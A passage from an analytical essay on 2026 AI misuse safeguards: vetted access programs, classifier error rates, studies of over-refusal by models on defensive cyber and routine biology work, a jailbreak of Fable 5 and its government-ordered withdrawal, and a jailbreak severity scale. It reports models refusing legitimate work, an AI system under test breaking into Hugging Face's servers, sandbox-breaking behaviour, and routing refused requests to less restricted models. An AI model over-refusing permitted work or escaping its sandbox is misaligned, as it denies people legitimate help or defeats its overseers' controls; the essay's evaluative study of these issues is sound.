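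Insiders are harder to stop because they already have permission to log in. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) reports that they used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where to find the model.

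The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. But within a day, unauthorised users had gained access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Checking the contractor's identity wouldn't have prevented this, because he was who he claimed to be.

Limits on the number of users, background checks and company-controlled devices help prevent misuse, but Anthropic mostly relies on organisations to attest that they have these measures. It also asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. A dishonest employee could still test a system without approval, and the model might not detect this.

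Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's approval doesn't mean a company is ready to use such a model. An approved company also has to decide which of its own staff need access. Anthropic recommends Red Team Access only for people who carry out offensive tests, and no special access for employees who don't do security work.

### Defenders left out

In July 2026, an OpenAI system under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes the investigation by the company's security team. To analyse the attack, the team had to give an AI model the attacker's commands and code. Safeguards on the commercial models the team tried blocked this work, so it ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With AI, the team reconstructed the attack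 from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Ondrejka, an executive at a company that sells AI software to the military, acknowledges a commercial interest in looser access rules. But the case shows why defenders need approval before an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and even that quick a turnaround is slow when an attack is already under way.

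Individuals can apply only for the lower tier at both companies, even if they write exploits for a living. A new testing firm may struggle to prove its experience, while a large one can point to its accreditations. This is partly unavoidable, because a criminal can also register a company and put up a website.

Foreign defenders also depend on decisions made in the United States. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. When the government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for a set of US organisations. The Italian technology company noze warned in its commentary *GPT-5.6 Sol* that European businesses might not be among the few approved partners for the most advanced models.

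Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its October version, listed reasons an organisation might be refused, including the laws it operates under, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. These concerns are reasonable, since such customers may use the same skills to attack or spy. But a hospital under an intrusive government may need the help as much as any other hospital, and it can't change its country's laws.

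The companies' main reply is that access is widening. Project Glasswing began with about fifty organisations, and the June additions came from more than fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the additions included power, water and healthcare companies, and that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly gained access too. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised further expansion in the United States and overseas.

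Anthropic and OpenAI also offer help that doesn't require direct access. Anthropic lets business customers scan their code with Mythos and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved security companies can use its restricted models on behalf of customers. This could help a small manufacturer that just wants its systems checked, but it does much less for a small security company, which may lose that manufacturer's business to an approved rival.

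### The privacy cost of keeping records for 30 days

Anthropic's 30-day retention policy covers both users' requests and the models' answers. When Anthropic introduced the policy in June, it applied to the public Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, even when customers used them through another company's service. Anthropic also uses the records to find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives.

Vetted security teams may have the most to lose from Anthropic's storage of their requests, which can contain private code, stolen passwords from an investigation or details of flaws that nobody has fixed. If a company takes two weeks to repair a flaw, Anthropic may hold a description of it while attackers can still exploit it. An intruder who reached the records could learn how to attack many companies at once. Individual applicants must also prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live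 selfie.

Forrester is also concerned that data kept for safety monitoring might become visible to the US government, because the policy was introduced around the same time as a voluntary federal framework for sharing new models before release. That framework covers models rather than customers' conversations, so the timing is weak evidence of any plan to share the records. A foreign company might still worry that US authorities could demand them.

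Anthropic's reply begins with its rules on logging access and deleting data, which reduce the risk of misuse inside the company. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledged customers' complaints about data retention and promised steps to address them.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is the more substantial response. It will let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control while Anthropic's automated monitoring checks it, so their secrets would no longer be held in a central store. It isn't generally available yet, and a small firm may not qualify. Until then, some organisations that are already exempt from data retention can stay exempt. OpenAI likewise decides exemptions separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include one.

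Records matter most in Red Team Access, where monitoring is one of the few protections left. A designer who wants to keep them for less time should first check how long real attacks take, because a system that deletes them after a day could miss an attack that lasts a week.

### Companies that decide who counts as a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power in the security industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone.

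This creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells its own security product, so some applicants may also be its competitors. Even a company acting in good faith finds it easier to trust customers it already knows. Anthropic's rules also let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The companies can reply that somebody has to decide, and that their published criteria are fairer than private lobbying. Since October, defenders have been able to apply to Anthropic through a public portal and see what evidence each tier requires. OpenAI says buying its services doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. But some of its criteria remain vague. One is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours large and well-known companies.

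Independent vetting would deal with the conflict more directly. Under Wybitul's proposal, outside companies would verify credentials, though the developer could still decide which ones to accept. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could also hear appeals. For now, a defender whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application.

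## Measuring both kinds of error

Vetting lets some security testers and biologists past a classifier, but everyone else still depends on its accuracy. A developer has to measure both the share of harmful requests that a guardrail stops and the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first measure, and a model with no guardrails would get a perfect score on the second.

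### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It stops 99 malicious requests, misses one and blocks 9,999 legitimate ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags, about one in 100, are correct.

The general formula is:

*share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)*

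Here *p* is the base rate, *c* is the share of malicious requests the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. When the base rate is one in 10,000, catching more malicious requests barely changes the result. Even a classifier that caught all 100 would be right only about once in 100 flags. Reducing the false-positive rate makes a much bigger difference:

| Classifier | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Flags that are right |
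|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | About 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 99 | About 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Wrongly flags 1%, with a second check | 89 | About 500 | 1 in 7 |

In the last row, a slower and more thorough classifier rechecks every flagged request. It confirms 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the legitimate ones. This clears about 9,500 legitimate requests but also ten malicious ones, so misses rise from one to eleven.

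The second classifier works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the word "exploit", the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms. A human reviewer might do better, but reviewing all 10,098 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. Reviewing only the 590 or so that remain after the second classifier would take about 49 hours.

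A developer can also block a request if either of two classifiers flags it, which catches more malicious requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic added a classifier in this way in July 2026 to stop a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known technique, and the catch rate for misuse in general could be much lower.

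A guardrail can be worthwhile even if 99% of its flags are wrong. In the first invented case for the decision rule, each malicious request about an industrial controller caused $100,000 of expected harm, and each blocked legitimate request cost $5. The classifier in the table's first row would prevent $9.9 million of harm and cost honest users about $50,000. If a successful attack did only $10,000 of damage, the same classifier would prevent just $9,900 of harm and still cost users about $50,000. The developer could then justify it only by reducing the false positives, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would lower the cost to about $5,000.

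### What to count, and how

The same classifier can seem much better or worse depending on whether the developer counts requests, sessions or whole tasks. A false alarm rate that seems negligible for a chatbot can make an agent unreliable, because each task takes many steps. If an agent needs 50 steps to investigate a break-in, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the classifier has about a 40% chance of interrupting the investigation at least once. With a 0.1% chance per step, it is about 5%.

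Missed harmful requests are harder to count than false alarms. A developer can have people review a sample of blocked requests to see how many were legitimate, but it has no list of the harmful requests its classifier missed. Testers therefore have to send harmful requests themselves and count how many get through. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If none of 100 test requests gets through, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers may also try methods that the testers didn't think of.

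### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed how three AI models responded to 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams in the United States defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from an authorised defender, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

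The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused most often on system hardening, which is some of the most clearly defensive work because it means changing a system's settings and software to make it harder to attack. Besides outright refusals, these figures include answers that told the student to consult a professional and answers too general to act on. A student under attack would get little from either, but a study that counted only outright refusals would probably find a lower rate.

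The models also refused more often when students said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. Students might have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, so the researchers also rewrote refused requests to remove the mention. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the mention itself caused some refusals, though the models might have answered a few of those requests on a second try anyway.

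The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests that both mentioned authorisation and used words such as "exploit" or "payload". But the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests, so the rate is very uncertain.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, because attackers often make false ones. A model is right not to trust a claim it can't check. But treating the claim as evidence of bad intent penalises honest users for explaining themselves, while an attacker can leave the claim out.

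Avoiding suspicious words may not help much either. The team trained a program to predict refusals and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.83 using a numerical representation of the whole request, but only 0.57 using just the suspicious words and mentions of authorisation. The models seem to have refused requests because they generally resembled attacks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024. Today's models are far more capable and often have separate classifiers around them, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for current products. The study also included no malicious requests, so it can't show whether Claude's extra refusals would have prevented any harm.

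### Routine biology and concealed threats

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) measured both kinds of error in newer models. The test gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks adapted from published work and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological danger. In one routine task, the user wants molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a request that resembles antivenom research. In one dangerous task, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent has to examine an attached file to learn that it is toxic.

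The team tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model work as an agent. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each combination attempted every task three times:

| Type of task | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine research | 7% | 74% |
| Concealed threat | 1% | 62% |

On this test, nearly every combination refused routine research more often than concealed threats. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the share of misuses caught divided by the share of legitimate uses caught was below 1. Refusing tasks at random would give a ratio of about 1, so most of the guardrails did worse than chance.

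Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more threats, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues interpret this as evidence that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because a more cautious system would refuse more of everything even if it judged the tasks well. The higher refusal rate on routine work supports their interpretation much more strongly.

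Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which can block a request before the model examines the attached files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

The team also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed threats, up from 13%. The filters still blocked so many requests that few judgements were left to study, so this is only weak evidence that closer reasoning helps. In one setup, GPT-5.5 itself also now wrongly refused 20% of the routine tasks.

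The benchmark is deliberately hard for filters because its routine tasks contain alarming words such as "pathogen", while its dangerous tasks mostly avoid them. Real malicious requests may be easier to recognise, so these results don't show what share of real misuse a filter would catch. The routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of them. About 43% of the tasks are threats, a far higher share than in ordinary use, so a developer would have to adjust for that difference before estimating what share of a filter's flags would be correct.

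### Fable's block rate since June

Anthropic has published figures on how often Fable's safeguards intervene since it launched the model in June 2026. They show a large fall, but each one measures something different:

| Date | Change | Reported result | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launched | Under 5% | Sessions in which any safeguard triggered |
| August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks across its products |
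| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer than 5.1 | Blocks in early testing of three products |

The launch average was much less reassuring for scientists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. This suggests that the safeguards intervened on roughly four questions in ten. Another version of the article, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, reports a refusal rate of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers a wider range of subjects.

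In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. Low over-refusal on those topics doesn't help a biologist or a security tester, whose requests are the most likely to trigger the classifiers.

Anthropic spent several weeks on the August rewrite of the biology classifier's rules, which it calls a constitution, and asked internal and external experts for comments. The retrained classifier was better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, so the company narrowed the safety margin.

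Complaints continued after the revision. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one user's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These two reductions would be nearly the same if almost every fallback had been a mistake about a simple question. But if many fallbacks involved professional research, which Fable still doesn't help with, the overall reduction could be much smaller than the reduction on benign elementary requests, so it matters which one Anthropic measured.

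The September reduction in cyber interventions with Fable 5.1 came partly from a change in the rules. According to Anthropic's system card, the safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as before, except that the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. Blocking a user who asked Fable 5 to search for a difficult flaw was correct under the old rules. Allowing that request under the new rules reduces the number of blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic also says it made the safeguards more precise, but it didn't separate the two effects.

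The remaining safeguards still reduce what the model can do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The gap is a useful measure of false positives because it shows how much work a user loses even when a weaker model answers instead.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Combining the cyber figure with the September one gives only a rough estimate, because the September fall was measured per session in Claude Code and the later one in early testing across three products. If cyber interventions fell to 40% of their earlier level and then to 40% of that, 16% would remain.

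### Why fewer blocks reveal little about missed harm

Suppose the developer in the first example reduces its 10,098 flags by 60%. If every request it releases is legitimate, the classifier still stops 99 malicious requests. If the developer also releases 50 malicious requests by mistake, flags fall by 60.5% instead of 60%, a difference that would be easy to overlook, but the classifier now misses 51 malicious requests instead of one. Malicious requests are so rare that the number of flags barely changes when a classifier starts missing them.

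The number of blocks can also fall without any change to the classifier. A biologist who gives up on Fable and uses another model no longer triggers it. If enough biologists leave because Fable has become useless to them, the block rate falls.

Anthropic did test for missed harm. Before the June launch, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A reward programme for finding jailbreaks ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, though Anthropic said Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic also commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and found no evidence of a jailbreak it rated critical.

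These tests make it unlikely that Fable's safeguards are easy to defeat. But hours of testing without a critical jailbreak don't give a miss rate, so they don't show whether each new version misses a larger share of harmful requests than the last. The August announcement gave no miss rate for the new biology classifier. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. Readers could check this if the company published results from running the same harmful requests on both versions.

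OpenAI's September figures for GPT-6 Astra have the opposite gap. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt had a separate 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten different jailbreaks might still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training the model, so its classifiers and account monitoring may stop some of those attempts.

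The increase in refused jailbreaks doesn't show how often Astra refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. But the announcement gave no figure for legitimate requests refused, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from recognising attacks better and how much from refusing more requests of every kind.

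### Defenders' complaints

Security professionals began complaining about Fable 5 soon after its release. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the safeguards sent his routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8. TokenKarma, quoting TechCrunch, reports that the model refused Matt Suiche of Magnet Forensics when he asked for secure code. The researcher Valentina Palmiotti said it refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection to cybersecurity.

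Such complaints help a developer find mistakes, but they can't show how common the mistakes are, since people rarely post about a request that worked. These complaints also predate the changes in Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, made a broader complaint in August. It calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty", and argues that attackers avoid it by choosing models that don't refuse. Its main example is the Hugging Face investigation. Talos points out that OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails from the model that broke in, and says having to switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response.

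The case shows that a false positive can cost far more than the $5 in the invented examples. Talos doesn't say how long the delay lasted, so the cost is hard to estimate. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to recover because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital's security team might have had no other model ready.

Talos overstates the contrast between defenders and attackers, since some attackers use commercial models too. But a defender in the middle of an attack can't wait and try another model the way an attacker usually can.

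Talos advises security teams to start by measuring how often their models refuse requests. It also suggests a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a less restricted model under the team's own control. Both suggestions are sensible. A team should test its models on typical emergency work before an emergency happens, and count vague or incomplete answers as well as outright refusals. Its refusal rate would show how much the guardrail hinders the team, but not how many attacks it prevents elsewhere. Only the developer, or an outside tester with enough access, can measure both.

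### Figures to demand

Before accepting a guardrail as adequate, a reader should ask the developer for these figures:

| Figure | What to check |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests missed | How many requests the testers sent, who the testers were, and whether they used jailbreaks and repeated attempts |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | Whether the requests came from real users, with separate results for fields such as malware analysis and virology |
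| Share of long tasks interrupted | How many steps the tasks had, and whether the agent could recover after a block |
| Share of flags that are right | Whether people reviewed a random sample of blocked requests |
| Cost of each kind of mistake | How much time a block wastes, how good the fallback is, and how much harm a missed request could do |
| Change since the previous version | Whether both versions faced the same tests, and which activities the developer newly allows or forbids |

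The reader should decide what rates are acceptable before seeing the results.

Some of these results could help attackers if the developer published them in full. For example, a list of the test requests that got through would show attackers what to try. The developer can publish the rates and let an independent tester examine the requests in private.

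## Responding when a guardrail fails after release

Someone may find a way past a guardrail after release, however carefully the developer tested it. The developer then has to work out how serious the failure is, often within hours, and decide whether to repair the guardrail or withdraw the model. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government effectively made that decision for the company.

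### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

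On the afternoon of Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

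The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's position as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known.

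Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little new help, but the jailbreak might also have worked on harder flaws than those in the report.

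Anthropic also trained the additional classifier described in the previous section. It says researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's case for barring the model looks weak, because its own researchers thought even the old safeguards were that strong.

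Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained barred. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. It had fewer guardrails than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

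### Why export control fits badly

Export control, where the term "dual use" comes from, was designed mainly for goods and technical information that leave a country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of these powers to regulate a particular frontier model. The government used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs.

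The order applied inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled blueprints to a French colleague in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to France. But that engineer hands over the technology itself, whereas someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers. The model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The best counterargument is that a rival could obtain some of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on enough of another model's answers. But the rules for deemed exports don't cover the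 finished form of a computer program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis at least plausible. Some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking those answers. To justify barring foreigners from the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's guardrails couldn't block such answers. He points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the law hadn't traditionally covered it.

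The provision cited in the letter also concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

Even if the order was lawful, nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian hospital's security team. It also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have helped repair the guardrail. A licence requirement works much better for a shipment of sensors, which has a known buyer and destination, than for a public service with hundreds of millions of users.

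### How serious is a jailbreak?

Part of the problem in June was that the company and the government had no common way to describe the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests in the safety margin, from those that unlock a specific harmful task or a whole class of them. After the order was lifted, it published a more detailed draft scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

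| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers substantially speed up even experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It quickly leads to a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

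The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is informational whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in software that many other programs use. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbreak led a model to the same finding today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is public and an attacker could detect it with any scanner.

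This is the right way to measure uplift, but the rating then depends on a good comparison with other tools. A developer has an incentive to find that other models can do the same, so an independent tester should repeat the comparison. The tester should also try the jailbreak on harder tasks than the original report used. Otherwise a powerful technique could score zero because its discoverer tried it only on something easy.

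The Amazon jailbreak would probably rate as "informational" on Anthropic's scale, since, according to Anthropic, every model tested could produce the same demonstration. But this rating isn't an independent judgment of the dispute, because Anthropic published the scale afterward.

Developers can raise a rating above the calculated level but can't lower it. They may raise it if the jailbreak has produced a single very dangerous answer, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if it rarely works. They may also raise it if they have no quick way to fix the problem.

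### When to patch and when to withdraw

The scale measures the danger of a jailbreak, but a developer also needs to know the downsides of each possible response. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't specify when it would withdraw a model.

Suppose a model brings its users $10 million of benefit a day, and a proper repair will take two weeks. Until then, the developer can leave the model as it is, block all cybersecurity requests, or withdraw the model. Blocking the topic costs honest users $300,000 a day. In these invented cases, it prevents 95% of the harm from the first two jailbreaks but only 10% from the third, which also gets past the block:

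| Expected harm from the jailbreak per day | Total cost per day if left alone | Total cost per day if the topic is blocked | Total cost per day if withdrawn | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $300,500 | $10 million | Leave the model available and patch |
| $5 million | $5 million | $550,000 | $10 million | Block the topic and patch |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45.3 million | $10 million | Withdraw until repaired |

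Each total is the remaining harm plus the benefit that honest users lose. Withdrawal is the best response only in the last case, where the harm is very large and a narrower restriction doesn't work. A low rating on Anthropic's scale therefore warrants an ordinary patch. A high or critical rating warrants an immediate restriction, then withdrawal if that fails.

The developer may not know at first which case it faces. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the jailbreak belongs in the last row and a three-in-four chance that it belongs in the first. Leaving the model as it is for a day would cause about $12.5 million of expected harm, while withdrawing it would cost $10 million. A short suspension can be worthwhile while someone tests the jailbreak, but the developer should end it if the tests show little danger.

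By this reasoning, the government could perhaps have justified taking Fable 5 offline for a day or two. An 18-day suspension is much harder to justify if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic could have sent all cyber requests to Opus 4.8 during that time and left the rest of the service running.

### Who should be able to stop a release

There is a good case for giving a government the power to stop a dangerous release, because a developer has a financial reason to keep a model available even when other people bear most of the risk. If the guardrails failed on a model with strong hacking skills, waiting for the company to agree to stop the release could be disastrous. Anthropic, an AI developer, supports such a power, provided the law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

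Critics of the June order mostly objected to how the government used its power. Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026)* what standards and evidence Lutnick had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

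The lack of standards was more troubling because the government was quarreling with Anthropic over military contracts, and some critics suspected retaliation. Rasser argues that the order was a mistake even if its technical basis was sound, because officials had no trusted process for checking one company's claims against another's. He wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and could impose remedies short of a shutdown. Companies might try to influence such an agency, but a private company's report had already led to a worldwide withdrawal in June, and that report may not have been independently checked.

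The letter that ended the controls didn't settle these questions. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right of appeal.

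Another worry is that sudden withdrawals drive users to foreign open-weight models, which American officials cannot shut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as available across borders. A Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free from export-control risk.

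Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order, but the order probably affected the marketing more than the models, since a company can't train a leading model that quickly. They also report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. That share had been rising since late 2024, so the order can't explain most of it. Still, a hospital abroad that lost Fable 5 without warning has a sensible reason to keep a model on its own computers. If that model has weaker guardrails, the order may have made misuse easier in the long run.

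### A voluntary system that works like licensing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the Fable order, rules out mandatory licences for releasing AI models. It sets up voluntary testing instead, in which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that the company didn't want this to become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

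*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that companies can't freely refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. I think "de facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch, since OpenAI waited for official approval. In one respect, the arrangement is worse than a formal licence, because a company can't read the requirements in advance or know when it has met them.

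The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to disclose the contents (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement to settle a freedom-of-information dispute with a non-profit.

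The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish its thresholds, deadlines and appeals process.

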